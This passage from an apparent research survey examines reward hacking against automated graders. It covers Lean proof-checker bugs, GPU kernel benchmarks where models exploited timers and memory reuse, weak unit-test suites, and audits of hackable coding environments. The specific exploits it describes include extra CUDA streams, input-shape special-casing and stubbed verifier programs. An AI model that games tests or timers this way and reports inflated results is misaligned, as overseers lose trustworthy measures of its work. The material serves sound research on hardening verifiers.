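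Two programs can therefore give the same wrong verdict without a shared bug, if one output triggers a different bug in each. This is unlikely in a proof selected only for passing Lean's proof kernel, but more likely when a person or training process selects proofs for passing both checkers. According to the postmortem, Kumar believed that the timing was coincidental but could not rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested instead that strong models had recently become able to find this bug.

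The postmortem still treats the episode as evidence for independent checking, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs and updating either program would have exposed it. The Lean 4.32.2 release notes (2026) accordingly urge anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to upgrade both nanoda and Lean.

More bugs followed as the developers reviewed the code. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.0, released in August, list five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Two of the five also affected Comparator unless the user had turned on an external checker such as nanoda. In those two cases, a separately written proof kernel gave protection that a sandbox and a trusted statement did not. By comparison, nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's proof kernel during its release history.

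### A one-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

A bug that became known in September 2026 was in Lean's compiled code, not its proof kernel. The security firm Trail of Bits found it while using GPT-5.6 to test a code-review method (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*). The bug affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1.

The bug was in a low-level function that extracts part of a string. When asked for a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition returns the empty string, but the compiled version returned the entire original string. In a proof, Lean's ordinary evaluator follows the definition, while the tactic `native_decide` runs compiled code and accepts the answer through an axiom. Trail of Bits used the evaluator to prove that the piece was empty and `native_decide` to prove that it was not. They then used the contradiction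 to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's editor showed the blue ticks that normally mark a checked proof.

Trail of Bits does not report running the proof through nanoda or lean4lean. Neither checker alone could have determined whether the proof was sound, because external checkers have no access to Lean's compiler and cannot repeat the computation. At most, they could confirm that the theorem follows from the axiom that `native_decide` added, and any statement follows from a false axiom. `#print axioms` did expose the problem by listing a fourth axiom, for the compiled computation, alongside the three standard ones. Comparator or SafeVerify should therefore reject the proof if set to allow only the standard three.

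A grader needs a list of permitted axioms rather than a list of forbidden ones. Up to Lean version 4.28.0, proofs that used native computation depended on an axiom named `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since version 4.29.0, according to Lean's manual, each native computation introduces a separately named axiom. A grader that searched only for the old name would have stopped catching these proofs after a routine upgrade.

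A Lean developer proposed a fix for the unsafe memory access about 90 minutes after Trail of Bits reported it, and the project merged the fix about three hours after the report. Five days after the report, another contributor removed the remaining mismatch between the definition and the compiled code. Both changes are in the release candidate for version 4.34.0.

### Running the checkers on the same proofs

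Lean Kernel Arena, which Lean (2026) mentions in slides from June, makes differential testing of proof checkers routine. It runs each checker on valid proofs, invalid proofs and corner cases where either verdict is acceptable. The arena had five checkers in February (Breitner, 2026). It now has 36 entries, including several variants of the same program, and 97 invalid proofs.

Lean's proof kernel, nanoda and lean4lean now reject all 97 invalid proofs, though some of these tests reproduce bugs that developers have already fixed. Nine of the 36 entries accept at least one. Six of those nine accept the same invalid proof, which tests how a checker handles a computation rule for nested inductive types. The six are written in Rust, Fortran, C++, Lean and a language called Vow, so a different programming language is weak evidence of a different set of bugs. The six checkers may not have acquired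 this bug independently, because at least two pairs are each variants of one project and others may have borrowed from a common design.

The checkers also differ in their false negatives. The arena lists seven valid proofs that lean4lean rejects. For nanoda, it does not distinguish rejected proofs from other failures, such as crashes.

### Statements that do not say what the problem meant

All of these tools take the theorem statement as given, but the statement itself can be defective. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* ran automatic tests on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in total, and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, the tests produced machine-checkable evidence of a serious defect, such as a counterexample, contradictory assumptions or an unsound axiom. These numbers are not error rates, because many versions contain copies of the same problems.

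Half of the 398 were axioms in ProverBench, a benchmark that DeepSeek published with its prover. If a file declares the desired result as an axiom, a solver can cite it and claim a proof. A solver can exploit placeholders in a similar way, because Lean lets later code cite a theorem whose proof is only `sorry`. A list of permitted axioms blocks both tricks and `native_decide`.

The paper is less convincing when it says that Comparator, which it recommends, does not defend against the `apply?` bug. Comparator requires the exported submission to contain the named theorem. The bug kept the theorem out of the environment, so Comparator's documented procedure should reject such a proof.

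Most of the warnings concerned arithmetic. Lean treats 2/0 as 0 to keep every operation defined, and for natural numbers it also treats 2 − 3 as 0. The automatic tests flagged 1,518 cases of possible division by zero and 796 of natural-number subtraction. Many may be harmless, because the tests raise a warning whenever they cannot rule out the bad case.

One ProverBench problem is to find the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. Setting u = y − 2x turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, which leads to the formula u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. The formula in the benchmark's source has u and x swapped, and the Lean version also omits the definition of u. The resulting statement is false, so two sound checkers will both reject every attempted proof.

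Such errors lower scores. The researchers corrected 20 unprovable statements and gave both versions to two provers. Neither solved any of the originals, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected problems and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Statements weaker than the original problem raise scores, and provers scored lower on a version of the ProofNet benchmark with such statements repaired. Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved one of Paul Erdős's problems in a weaker form than he had intended, and people noticed the mistake only because the proof was trivial.

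Comparator's documentation gives an example in which a solver can prove the intended statement without giving the intended answer. The challenge asks the solver to fill in a proposition and prove that it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture. The challenge's author wants the answer True or False, but a solver can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Every proof kernel should accept this, so the documentation requires an additional verifier, possibly a person, for challenges of this kind.

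Language models can help find bad statements but produce many false alarms. On 92 problems from four benchmarks, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the labelled errors, yet only 24% of the errors it reported were real. The researchers recommend it for a first pass, with human experts making the final decision.

### Who asks for a second check, and what it costs

Evaluations more often require outside verification than a second proof kernel. In 2025 Rute told DeepSeek that its proofs could appear on PutnamBench's leaderboard only after the maintainer had verified them. The maintainer used SafeVerify, which relies on Lean's own kernel. Lean's developers built Comparator to support the AIMO competitions, which are mathematics contests for AI systems, but its sample configuration leaves the independent checker nanoda turned off.

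Companies that build provers have adopted similar tools. Mistral keeps a copy of SafeVerify on Reservoir. Axiom offers a service, described in AXLE's *verify proof*, that checks a submission against a formal statement and its definitions. Neither tool is described as having a separately written proof kernel. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues for stricter checking because "reinforcement learning agents will exploit every shortcut."

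Computing time is not a strong reason to omit a second proof kernel. Lean Kernel Arena measures how long each checker takes to check all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

| Checker | Time for mathlib | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's proof kernel | 33.7 minutes | 9.9 GB |
| lean4lean | 40.3 minutes | 9.9 GB |
| nanoda | 16.0 minutes | 5.9 GB |
| nano-lean, the fastest entry | 63 seconds | 5.0 GB |

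The arena calculates these times from the number of processor instructions, so they measure total work and don't reflect any speedup from running on several processors. They also exclude elaboration, which a grader must do anyway. On this measure, running nanoda as well as Lean's proof kernel increases the checking work by about half.

A training run checks many short proofs, and rechecking mathlib for each one would be wasteful. Users of lean4checker can avoid this by assuming that trusted modules are correct and checking only the new ones. Keeping the checkers up to date may take more effort than providing the extra computing power, since Kumar's false proof passed only because one copy of nanoda was a week out of date.

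## GPU code that exploited the benchmark's timer and correctness check

A grader for GPU code has to check whether a program's output is correct and measure how long it takes to run, and models have found ways to exploit both. Speed is an obvious choice of reward because faster GPU kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, and a machine can time them without human judgement.

Much of this work relies on *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 250 short programs written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The programs range from single operations, such as matrix multiplication, to whole neural networks. A model rewrites each program, usually in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors. The harness runs the original and the replacement on the same random inputs, checks that their outputs match within a small tolerance, and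 times both. The speed-up is the original's time divided by the replacement's.

A program that skips part of the work will probably look fast, and it can pass if the correctness check errs. A timer error can give even a correct program credit for speed it doesn't have. Timer errors are especially harmful in training because a speed-up has no upper limit. A false proof gets the same reward as a real one, but a false speed-up can get many times the reward of a real one. Suppose a group of eight programs contains seven with a real speed-up of 1.4 and one with a false speed-up of 18. The average is about 3.5, so the seven programs with real speed-ups get a negative advantage and training makes them less likely.

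### Work that the timer missed

In July 2025 a team called DeepReinforce presented a model it had trained to write fast GPU kernels. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team first trained DeepSeek-V3 on working CUDA programs and then applied Group Relative Policy Optimization with the measured speed-up as the reward. The abstract on the paper's Hugging Face page claims an average speed-up of 17.7 times across the 250 tasks, but most of that speed-up was not real.

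A GPU takes its work from queues called streams, and the main program adds work to a stream without waiting for the results. KernelBench's timer put a start marker and an end marker into the main stream and measured the time between them. The policy learned to write programs that opened additional streams and did their work there, so the GPU could reach the end marker while that work was still running. The harness waited for all streams only after recording the end marker, so the output could still be complete and correct when the harness checked it.

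DeepReinforce's *CUDA-L1* (2025), a web page about the project, reports that 82 of the 250 programs (32.8%) used this loophole. They produced an overall measured speed-up of about 18 times, although the computation itself was no faster. The team found that prompt instructions were not enough to prevent the trick, so it changed the timer. The main stream now waits for any additional streams to finish before the harness records the end marker.

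| CUDA-L1 on KernelBench (Nvidia A100) | Original results | Corrected results |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speed-up | 17.7 | 3.12 |
| 75th percentile | 7.08 | 2.25 |
| Median speed-up | 1.81 | 1.42 |
| Largest speed-up | 449 | 120 |
| Programs that ran and gave correct output | 249 of 250 | 249 of 250 |

The mean fell by more than 80%, while the median, which a minority of extreme values hardly affects, fell by about 20%. The number of correct programs did not change, so nobody would have suspected a problem from the correctness results alone.

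The team had tested each program on 1,000 random inputs instead of the usual five, given each its own GPU and timed it for up to half an hour. If a speed-up exceeded 3, the team measured it again on a second GPU of the same type and accepted it only if the two results differed by less than 10%. These precautions deal with random variation, but they could not expose the stream trick because the second GPU ran the same timing code and would have reproduced the false result.

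The original abstract also cited speed-ups on other processors, such as 17.8x on the H100 and 16.5x on the L40, as evidence that the programs carried over to new hardware. The revised abstract gives 2.39x for the H100. Running the programs on other processors changed the test conditions but did not remove the grader's bug.

It is not clear who noticed the loophole first. Li and colleagues say they discovered it in their own experiments, and that such exploits often take careful human inspection to detect. But the inflated average had already appeared in the published abstract, and people outside the team had complained about the timing. The revised paper gives 3.12 in its abstract but still reports 17.7 in its results section.

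Two other exploits affected what the timed program computed. Some programs did less work by reducing settings such as the batch size. Others cached results by the input's memory address and returned the cached result when that address came up again, even if the data there had changed. DeepReinforce added a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to check the programs for tricks, and reports that it detected over 60% of them. This is useful as an additional check, but a policy could still learn the many exploits it misses.

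The largest speed-up in the corrected results, 120-fold, is still questionable. It came from a program that checks whether one setting is zero and, if so, skips the entire computation. DeepReinforce presents this as a mathematical shortcut, and it may well give the right output, because some KernelBench tasks have the same answer for every input. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) excluded three tasks whose original programs always return zero, a flaw that a better timer cannot fix.

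### Sakana AI's memory exploit

Five months earlier, Sakana AI had published false speed-ups from its AI CUDA Engineer. The system was an evolutionary search in which existing language models, with no further training, wrote GPU kernels, the harness scored them, and the search built on the best ones. Sakana AI reported that the system had optimised 186 of the 250 KernelBench tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times and gains of 50 times or more on a few operations. In the announcement, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025), Sakana AI claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times.

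Sakana had released its GPU kernels with its claims, so others could run them. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a repost of a press report, mentions a user who measured a threefold slowdown. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) records that Sakana conceded within days that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code". In a number of cases, the exploit had let the system avoid the correctness check. Sakana's post, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces, thanks readers who tested the kernels and names one, main_horse.

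Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an account by the benchmark's developers, lists among the common exploits a memory trick that lets a GPU kernel pass without doing anything. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) explains how it works. The harness first runs the original program, which leaves the correct output in the processor's memory. If the harness then releases that memory, the kernel being tested may receive the same region when it requests space, and can return the old contents as its own answer. The harness then compares the correct output with itself. Because the kernel computes nothing, it also runs very fast, so the flaw corrupts the measurements of both correctness and speed. Keeping the original output in memory until the comparison is over prevents the kernel from receiving that region.

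Like the simple search program that Ray ran against a faulty arithmetic grader, Sakana's system exploited a bug without changing any model's parameters.

Researchers at the company then wrote a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, described in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). To show why it was needed, they ran a newer version of their search on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's two easier levels. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, well above a rival model's published result, but it fell to 1.49 times without the tasks they judged exploitable. Some programs had passed KernelBench with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. In some of the flawed tasks, the correct outputs were so small that rounding errors could exceed them, and in others the outputs barely changed from one random input to the next.

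The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 shows how much flawed tasks had raised the average. It does not compare two harnesses on the same programs, so it is weak evidence about the value of a second grader. The design of robust-kbench is more relevant. It tests each GPU kernel with several input configurations and starting states, whereas KernelBench used one configuration, and it estimates running time in more than one way. One timing method may detect work hidden from another, and the disagreement would give researchers a reason to inspect the program.

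### The benchmark's harness as the reward

A public benchmark is useful because everyone reports scores from the same harness. This also makes the harness tempting to use as the training reward, since it is already built and produces the score the researchers will publish. If they train on it, the same program grades both training and the held-out evaluation.

CUDA-L1 went further and used the same 250 tasks for training and evaluation. Li and colleagues describe the evaluation protocol as similar to the training protocol, with 20 minutes of timing per task instead of 30. Sakana's original figures had the same weakness, because the company reported the speed-ups that its search had selected for.

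Repairing the public harness helps everyone, but training and evaluation still share a grader. Version 0.1 of KernelBench uses larger problems and more varied random inputs, but a policy trained on it could still learn to exploit any remaining bugs. Researchers can keep their results comparable by publishing the usual score alongside one from a harness not used in training. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses a related design for agents that optimise GPU kernels and algorithms. The agent sees only a proxy score that takes little compute, while the researchers also evaluate its code on a held-out set of realistic tasks.

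In both the Sakana and CUDA-L1 cases, outsiders supplied the second measurement after publication. One commenter on CUDA-L1's Hugging Face page tested five randomly chosen tasks and found speed-ups below 1.5 times. The commenter also listed several faults, including a mismatch between the two halves of the harness. Some programs stored results during the warm-up runs and used them to pass the correctness test, but gave wrong results afterwards. DeepReinforce replied that it had fixed the timer's synchronisation and added fairer comparisons.

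Five tasks are too few to estimate an average, and the commenter's figures are compatible with the corrected median of 1.42. Those figures also combine two corrections, because the commenter both repaired the timing and removed standard PyTorch and CUDA features that had sped up the generated programs but not the originals. Such an unfair comparison inflates the result even when the timer works.

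Outsiders can also inspect the code without running it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its system with Sakana's archive of about 30,000 GPU kernels. For each of 59 tasks, the researchers reviewed the code of the fastest kernel marked correct, and moved on to the next fastest if it gamed the benchmark or merely called PyTorch. This screens out visible tricks, but the researchers used Sakana's reported speed-ups for the kernels they accepted, so any timing error that the review missed would remain in the comparison.

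### Exploits under stricter tests in 2026

Later studies show that the problem persisted as models improved. Zhang and colleagues gave KernelBench tasks to seven models and kept the fastest correct program from five attempts. Under the standard protocol, the best model, GPT-5.5, had an average speed-up of 1.43. Under their stricter protocol, its average was 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch.

Most of that fall was unrelated to cheating. KernelBench had timed PyTorch with a standard hardware acceleration for matrix arithmetic turned off, and turning it on made the original PyTorch code much faster. This change alone affected 21.2% of the tasks. Hidden inputs with larger, smaller or negative numbers affected another 11.6%, and both changes affected 2.4%. In a separate test at lower numerical precision, where PyTorch uses the acceleration by default, GPT-5.5 achieved a 1.63× speed-up on the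 middle level of tasks, so its low overall score does not mean it cannot write fast GPU kernels.

The hidden inputs exposed exploits. One task asks for ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. KernelBench's random inputs contained no negative numbers, and GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned its input unchanged if it had the exact dimensions used in the benchmark, and otherwise computed ReLU properly. The reported speed-up was 374-fold. A second grader that tried inputs of other sizes would have accepted the program. Zhang and colleagues caught it by testing inputs of the same size that included negative numbers.

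Their protocol keeps the existing harness and adds tests to it, so it is only partly independent. To look for remaining exploits, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 read all 453 programs that still beat PyTorch. The researchers manually reviewed the six programs that both models flagged and found that four were hacks. There may have been more, because they reviewed only those six and because both judges were among the seven models that had written the programs. All seven worked from a single prompt without feedback, so the study measures how often such exploits occur without further training against this grader, but not how much training would increase them.

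*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) reports on an agent that could revise its programs repeatedly. The researchers' harness, built at Nvidia, runs each submission in an isolated process, fixes the processor's clock speed, clears its cache and scans the code for known tricks. They flagged 14.5% of the agent's submissions for reward hacking. The agent also exploited ambiguous descriptions in some tasks to get high speed-ups, and the researchers removed those tasks from the benchmark.

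*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each generated GPU kernel inside a complete system that serves a language model, and measures how quickly the system produces text. The timer and the accuracy test run in separate processes that the kernel cannot reach. If the kernel moves work to another stream, the text arrives later or comes out wrong.

*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes some hacks from reinforcement learning that even a perfect timer and output check would miss. Some programs called the original PyTorch operation and then passed the result through a GPU kernel that only copied it. Others defined a GPU kernel and never used it. Their outputs were correct and their times could be accurate, but they did not meet the task's requirement to write a new GPU kernel. A grader has to inspect the code to enforce that requirement.

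SOL-ExecBench also offers a check on timing that does not depend on a timer. For each task, its developers calculate the shortest time the hardware should need, based on the number of arithmetic operations, the amount of data to move and the processor's peak speeds. A measured time below that limit suggests that the timer is wrong or the program skipped some of the work, but it could also mean that the program found a better method. One CUDA-L1 program simply scaled rows instead of doing a full matrix multiplication, because one matrix had zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. It ran 64 times faster and gave the same answer. A limit calculated from the original program's operations could flag this valid speedup too, so someone would still have to read the code.

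## Unit tests as the reward for writing code

A unit test runs part of a program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. Developers collect these tests into suites and rerun them after each change. When a model learns to write code by RLVR, the reward comes from the suite, and a program usually has to pass every test to earn it.

A test suite can cover only a few of the possible inputs. Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises leap years, and the suite tests 2023, 2024 and 2025. A program that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 will pass and earn the full reward every time the policy writes it, although it gets 1900 wrong.

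Adding a test for 1900 closes that gap, but more tests don't help if the bug is in the harness. If the harness records a crash as a pass, a program that crashes immediately will pass every test, however many there are.

| Second grader | Gaps in the first suite | Faults in the first harness |
|---|---|---|
| More tests, same harness | Finds those that the new tests reach | Repeats them |
| Same tests, another harness | Repeats them | Can expose them |
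| Separately written tests, another harness | Finds those that the new tests reach | Can expose them |

### Patches that failed their own tests

Researchers in automated program repair encountered both problems years before language models wrote much code. A repair system tries changes to a faulty program and keeps a patch that passes the test suite. GenProg evolves patches, using the number of passed tests as the score to maximise. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects in open-source software. Two later systems, RSRepair and AE, had similarly impressive results.

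In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues applied the published patches, recompiled the programs, ran them on the test suites' inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones. Most of the patches gave a wrong output on at least one input from the suite they had supposedly passed.

| System | Patches checked | Wrong on the suite's own inputs | Defects reported fixed | Defects with a correct patch |
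|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 304 | 55 of 105 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 76 | 24 of 24 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 54 of 105 | 3 |

Two projects, the PHP interpreter and the image library libtiff, accounted for 322 of GenProg's 414 patches. PHP's test script is itself written in PHP, and GenProg's harness ran the script on the patched interpreter, so a bad patch could break the script that was supposed to test it. The harness checked only part of the script's exit status. That part is zero both after a normal finish and after a crash caused by a memory error, so the harness accepted patches that crashed the script.

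Of the 78 libtiff test scripts, 73 checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, and did not check its output. GenProg accepted 137 libtiff patches that produced wrong output. As far as Qi and colleagues could tell, libtiff's own developers had written the scripts, so the fault did not originate with GenProg.

RSRepair inherited the faulty checks because it used GenProg's testing infrastructure, so its success did little to confirm GenProg's. Only 5 of its 75 libtiff patches gave correct output on the suite's inputs. The evidence that AE had the same problem is weaker. Its patches failed in the same two projects, which Qi and colleagues call consistent with the same faulty checks, but they do not establish that AE ran the same scripts.

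Extra libtiff tests that checked only the exit status would have accepted the same patches. Qi and colleagues exposed those patches by keeping the test inputs and replacing the check. The other 110 GenProg patches did pass their tests, but the test suites were too weak. All but six of the 110 amounted to deleting functionality, often a feature that no other test used. For one libtiff defect, the patches removed a check for integer overflow and reopened a security hole that could let an attacker run code. The researchers had to write new tests to expose patches like these.

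The researchers also reran GenProg with repaired scripts and the new tests. It found 13 more patches, all wrong. After they added two tests to catch those, it found none. The better grader removed the false successes, but GenProg still could not find correct patches, either because its search space contained too few or because its search was close to random.

### Training on a leaky suite

GenProg searched for patches without training a model, so its failures don't show how a weak test suite affects a trained policy. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang tested this using existing gaps in the test suite of MBPP, a widely used benchmark of short Python tasks with about three tests each. An extension, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang trained one set of models on the original tests and another on only the extra tests, with the same tasks, random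 seeds and number of steps.

Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the design and the success criterion before seeing the results. The leaky suite would count as harmless on average if, with 95% confidence, models trained on the extra tests beat those trained on the leaky suite by less than 1.5 percentage points on held-out tasks, and if false positives did not grow during training. In the main experiment, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks for 400 steps, five times with each suite. Zhang then used the extra-test suites to score all the models on 292 held-out tasks.

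| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Trained on original tests | Trained on extra tests |
|---|---|---|
| Training programs that passed both suites, or the extra suite in the right-hand column | 49.97% | 50.42% |
| Training programs that passed only the original tests | 8.82% | No reward |
| Average training reward | 58.79% | 50.42% |

Programs that passed only the original tests account for the 8.37-point difference in reward. The models trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher on the held-out evaluation. The upper confidence bound on that difference was 0.75 points, half the permitted margin.

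Zhang classified all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but not the extra ones, and confirmed errors in 47.57%, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. In the others, the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task did not allow, required a particular convention or ran out of time. Zhang's first estimate of the error rate was 68.84%, but it fell as the review uncovered more such cases.

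The policy could earn reward for some wrong code throughout training, but it apparently did not learn to seek that reward. False positives made up about 15% of rewarded programs both early in training and at the end. Samples from the untrained models already contained most of the same wrong outputs. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and all 55 in the largest cluster were different. They shared no trick that the policy could reuse across tasks, unlike a keyword that fools an answer checker on every question.

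The training algorithm also gave false positives little advantage. When a group of responses contained both a correct program and a false positive, both received the same reward, so the update did not favour the false positive. It favoured wrong code only when every rewarded program in the group was a false positive. This happened in 11.9% of the groups in which any program passed, and the share did not grow.

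Zhang repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B, and used the same two models for the 800-step runs in which false positives did not multiply. The evidence for this is stronger for the DeepSeek model, because a four-point rise would have gone undetected in the Llama runs about 63% of the time.

This is good evidence that a natural gap in a test suite need not harm the policy. Scoring the held-out programs with the extra tests should, if anything, have favoured the models trained on those tests, but their lead was negligible. However, the models were small and the tasks short, and training raised held-out MBPP scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points. A loss of 1.5 points would have been more than half of that gain, so the measured bound of 0.75 points is more reassuring than the fact that the result met the criterion. The two sets of models also differed only in the tests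 used to train them, so the experiment did not test the effect of faults in a harness.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) supports the same conclusion on longer tasks. It trained models on SWE-Gym, a collection of software repair tasks, and added tests to 143 of 512 tasks. The training reward on those tasks fell by about 13 points. Nearly all of the fall came from stricter grading, since in two runs the models trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than models trained without them. The new tests caught only a quarter of the false positives in a sample, so most of the false rewards remained.

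The held-out results could not settle this question because the benchmarks used their original tests. Those tests also accept wrong patches, so a policy that had learned to write fewer of them would not necessarily have scored higher. The same study did find that models trained on audited tasks scored higher on both held-out benchmarks when the training sets were matched for size and difficulty.

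Agents that control a whole computer have more ways to earn an undeserved reward. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes agents that passed because they found leaked answers or because the verifier left out a check. Such a habit could carry over to other tasks more easily than an ordinary programming mistake would, so Zhang's result may not extend to these agents.

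### How many environments accept wrong code

An environment for training a coding agent combines a task, a machine to work on and a verifier. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 such tasks, taken from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. It grades each proposed fix with the project's tests. *UTBoost* (2025) added generated tests and found errors in 92 of 584 patches (15.7%) that had passed the original tests. On SWE-bench Lite, a different selection of tasks, the share was 28.4%.

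Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for tasks that a wrong patch could pass. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote deliberately incorrect patches, and Rajan ran each one through the benchmark's own harness. At least one passed on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On R2E-Gym, a collection built for training, the patch passed on 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result. The R2E-Gym figure might have been higher with more attempts, because Rajan tried only one patch per task there but up to three rounds on SWE-bench Verified.

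Both samples are small, and the 14 tasks came from only two projects. The count also depends on the model having written a wrong patch when asked to. Still, Rajan found that models submitted to SWE-bench Verified did better on the 14 hackable tasks than on the other 35. Across 134 submissions, the average difference was 14.14 points after adjusting for human ratings of difficulty. The reported confidence interval, 11.80 to 16.48, is probably too narrow, because all 134 submissions were tested on the same 49 tasks. If the 14 were easier in a way the ratings did not capture, adding more models would not reveal it.

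In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger audit, covering 1,968 command-line agent tasks. They told three recent models to pass the checks without doing the work. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%, even though they could not read the verifiers' code. One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. An agent passed by replacing the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the three expected lines.

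A language model sorted the hacks from the honest solutions, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked the first 49 tasks it flagged. These audits measure whether a model can hack a task when told to try, not how often a policy would find the hack during training, which also depends on how hard the honest solution is.

### Letting models attack and repair the verifier

Zhong and colleagues then automated the repairs. In their hacker-fixer loop, one model tries to pass the verifier without solving the task, and a second changes the verifier to block the exploit. A third then tries to solve the task as intended, and the loop keeps the change only if this solver still passes. The hacker can read the verifier's code, which helps it find weaknesses that an agent without access might discover later. Fixes to code that several tasks share go into a common repository so that the other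 tasks can use them.

The researchers ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and tested the results with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 77 tasks from Terminal Bench and the easiest level of KernelBench, whose timer and correctness check had already proved exploitable.

| Share accepted by the verifier | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench: exploits from public reports | 62% | 0% |
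| KernelBench: attacks without hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench: honest solutions | 98% | 98%, after a further repair |
| Terminal Bench: exploits from public reports | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench: attacks without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench: honest solutions | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench figures come from one task, which the researchers chose because all tasks at that level share a harness. Claude Opus 4.7, which comes from a different company than the models in the loop, also failed to break the final version, though it had succeeded in 61% of unhinted attacks on the original.

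But the loop's final KernelBench harness also rejected every honest solution. To save computing time, the researchers had used the benchmark's reference program in place of the solver model. That program never calls `load_inline`, the standard PyTorch function for loading custom GPU code, so it kept passing after the fixers blocked the function. The researchers showed the failed honest solutions to the fixer model and had it relax two defences. The harness then accepted 98% of honest solutions again, and the attacks still failed.

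The shared repository had helped spread the fault. During one update, a fixer noticed that `load_inline` no longer worked and repaired it, but later updates from the repository brought the faulty version back. Sharing code between verifiers makes it easy to spread overzealous fixes as well as good ones.

Hardening worked less well on Terminal Bench, which has more varied tasks. People devised the publicly reported exploits, and the loop blocks only the kinds of exploit that its hacker discovers. The acceptance rate for honest solutions also fell by 11 points, as much as the rate for the known exploits. In one task, the fixer compared agents' calculations with a reference, which stopped them from faking a result but also rejected honest programs that had added a legitimate term to the formula.

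Training and evaluation may still share the repaired verifier, as with version 0.1 of KernelBench, and therefore any exploit the hacker missed. Zhong and colleagues argue that a hacker from the same model generation as the policy is unlikely to miss what the policy would find. That is plausible, but the policy makes far more attempts during training than the hacker does, and each success changes what the policy tries next.

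### When two suites disagree

When a program passes the training suite but fails a second one, the program may contain a hack or an honest mistake, or the second suite may be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents how often tests reject good code. The company audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or problem description for 59.4% of them.

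In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details. One problem is to write a tool that reads Python type hints. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that comes from the original developer's code and isn't in the description, so a working solution without a function of that name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three faults.

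OpenAI chose problems that were hard for its model, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. OpenAI had already tried to remove such flaws in 2024 by having three experts review each problem. It has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI now labels its results page for the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, "Flawed".

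Flawed tests can also reward memorisation. One problem requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly call for. GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that such a parameter existed and predicted that the hidden tests would check for it. On a problem like this, a model that has seen the real fix may pass while a correct solution written from the description fails. A second suite that tested only the described behaviour would correctly accept the solution that the first suite rejected.

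Automatically generated tests need particular care. When Rajan had a model write tests to block the exploits from the audit, the project's own correct solution failed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. One test required an HTML-encoding function to decode HTML. A language model that judged the tests by reading them had approved many of those 65. It judged 10 of 11 weak tasks repaired, but only 3 remained repaired after Rajan discarded every test that the correct solution failed. Generating replacements raised the number to 9.

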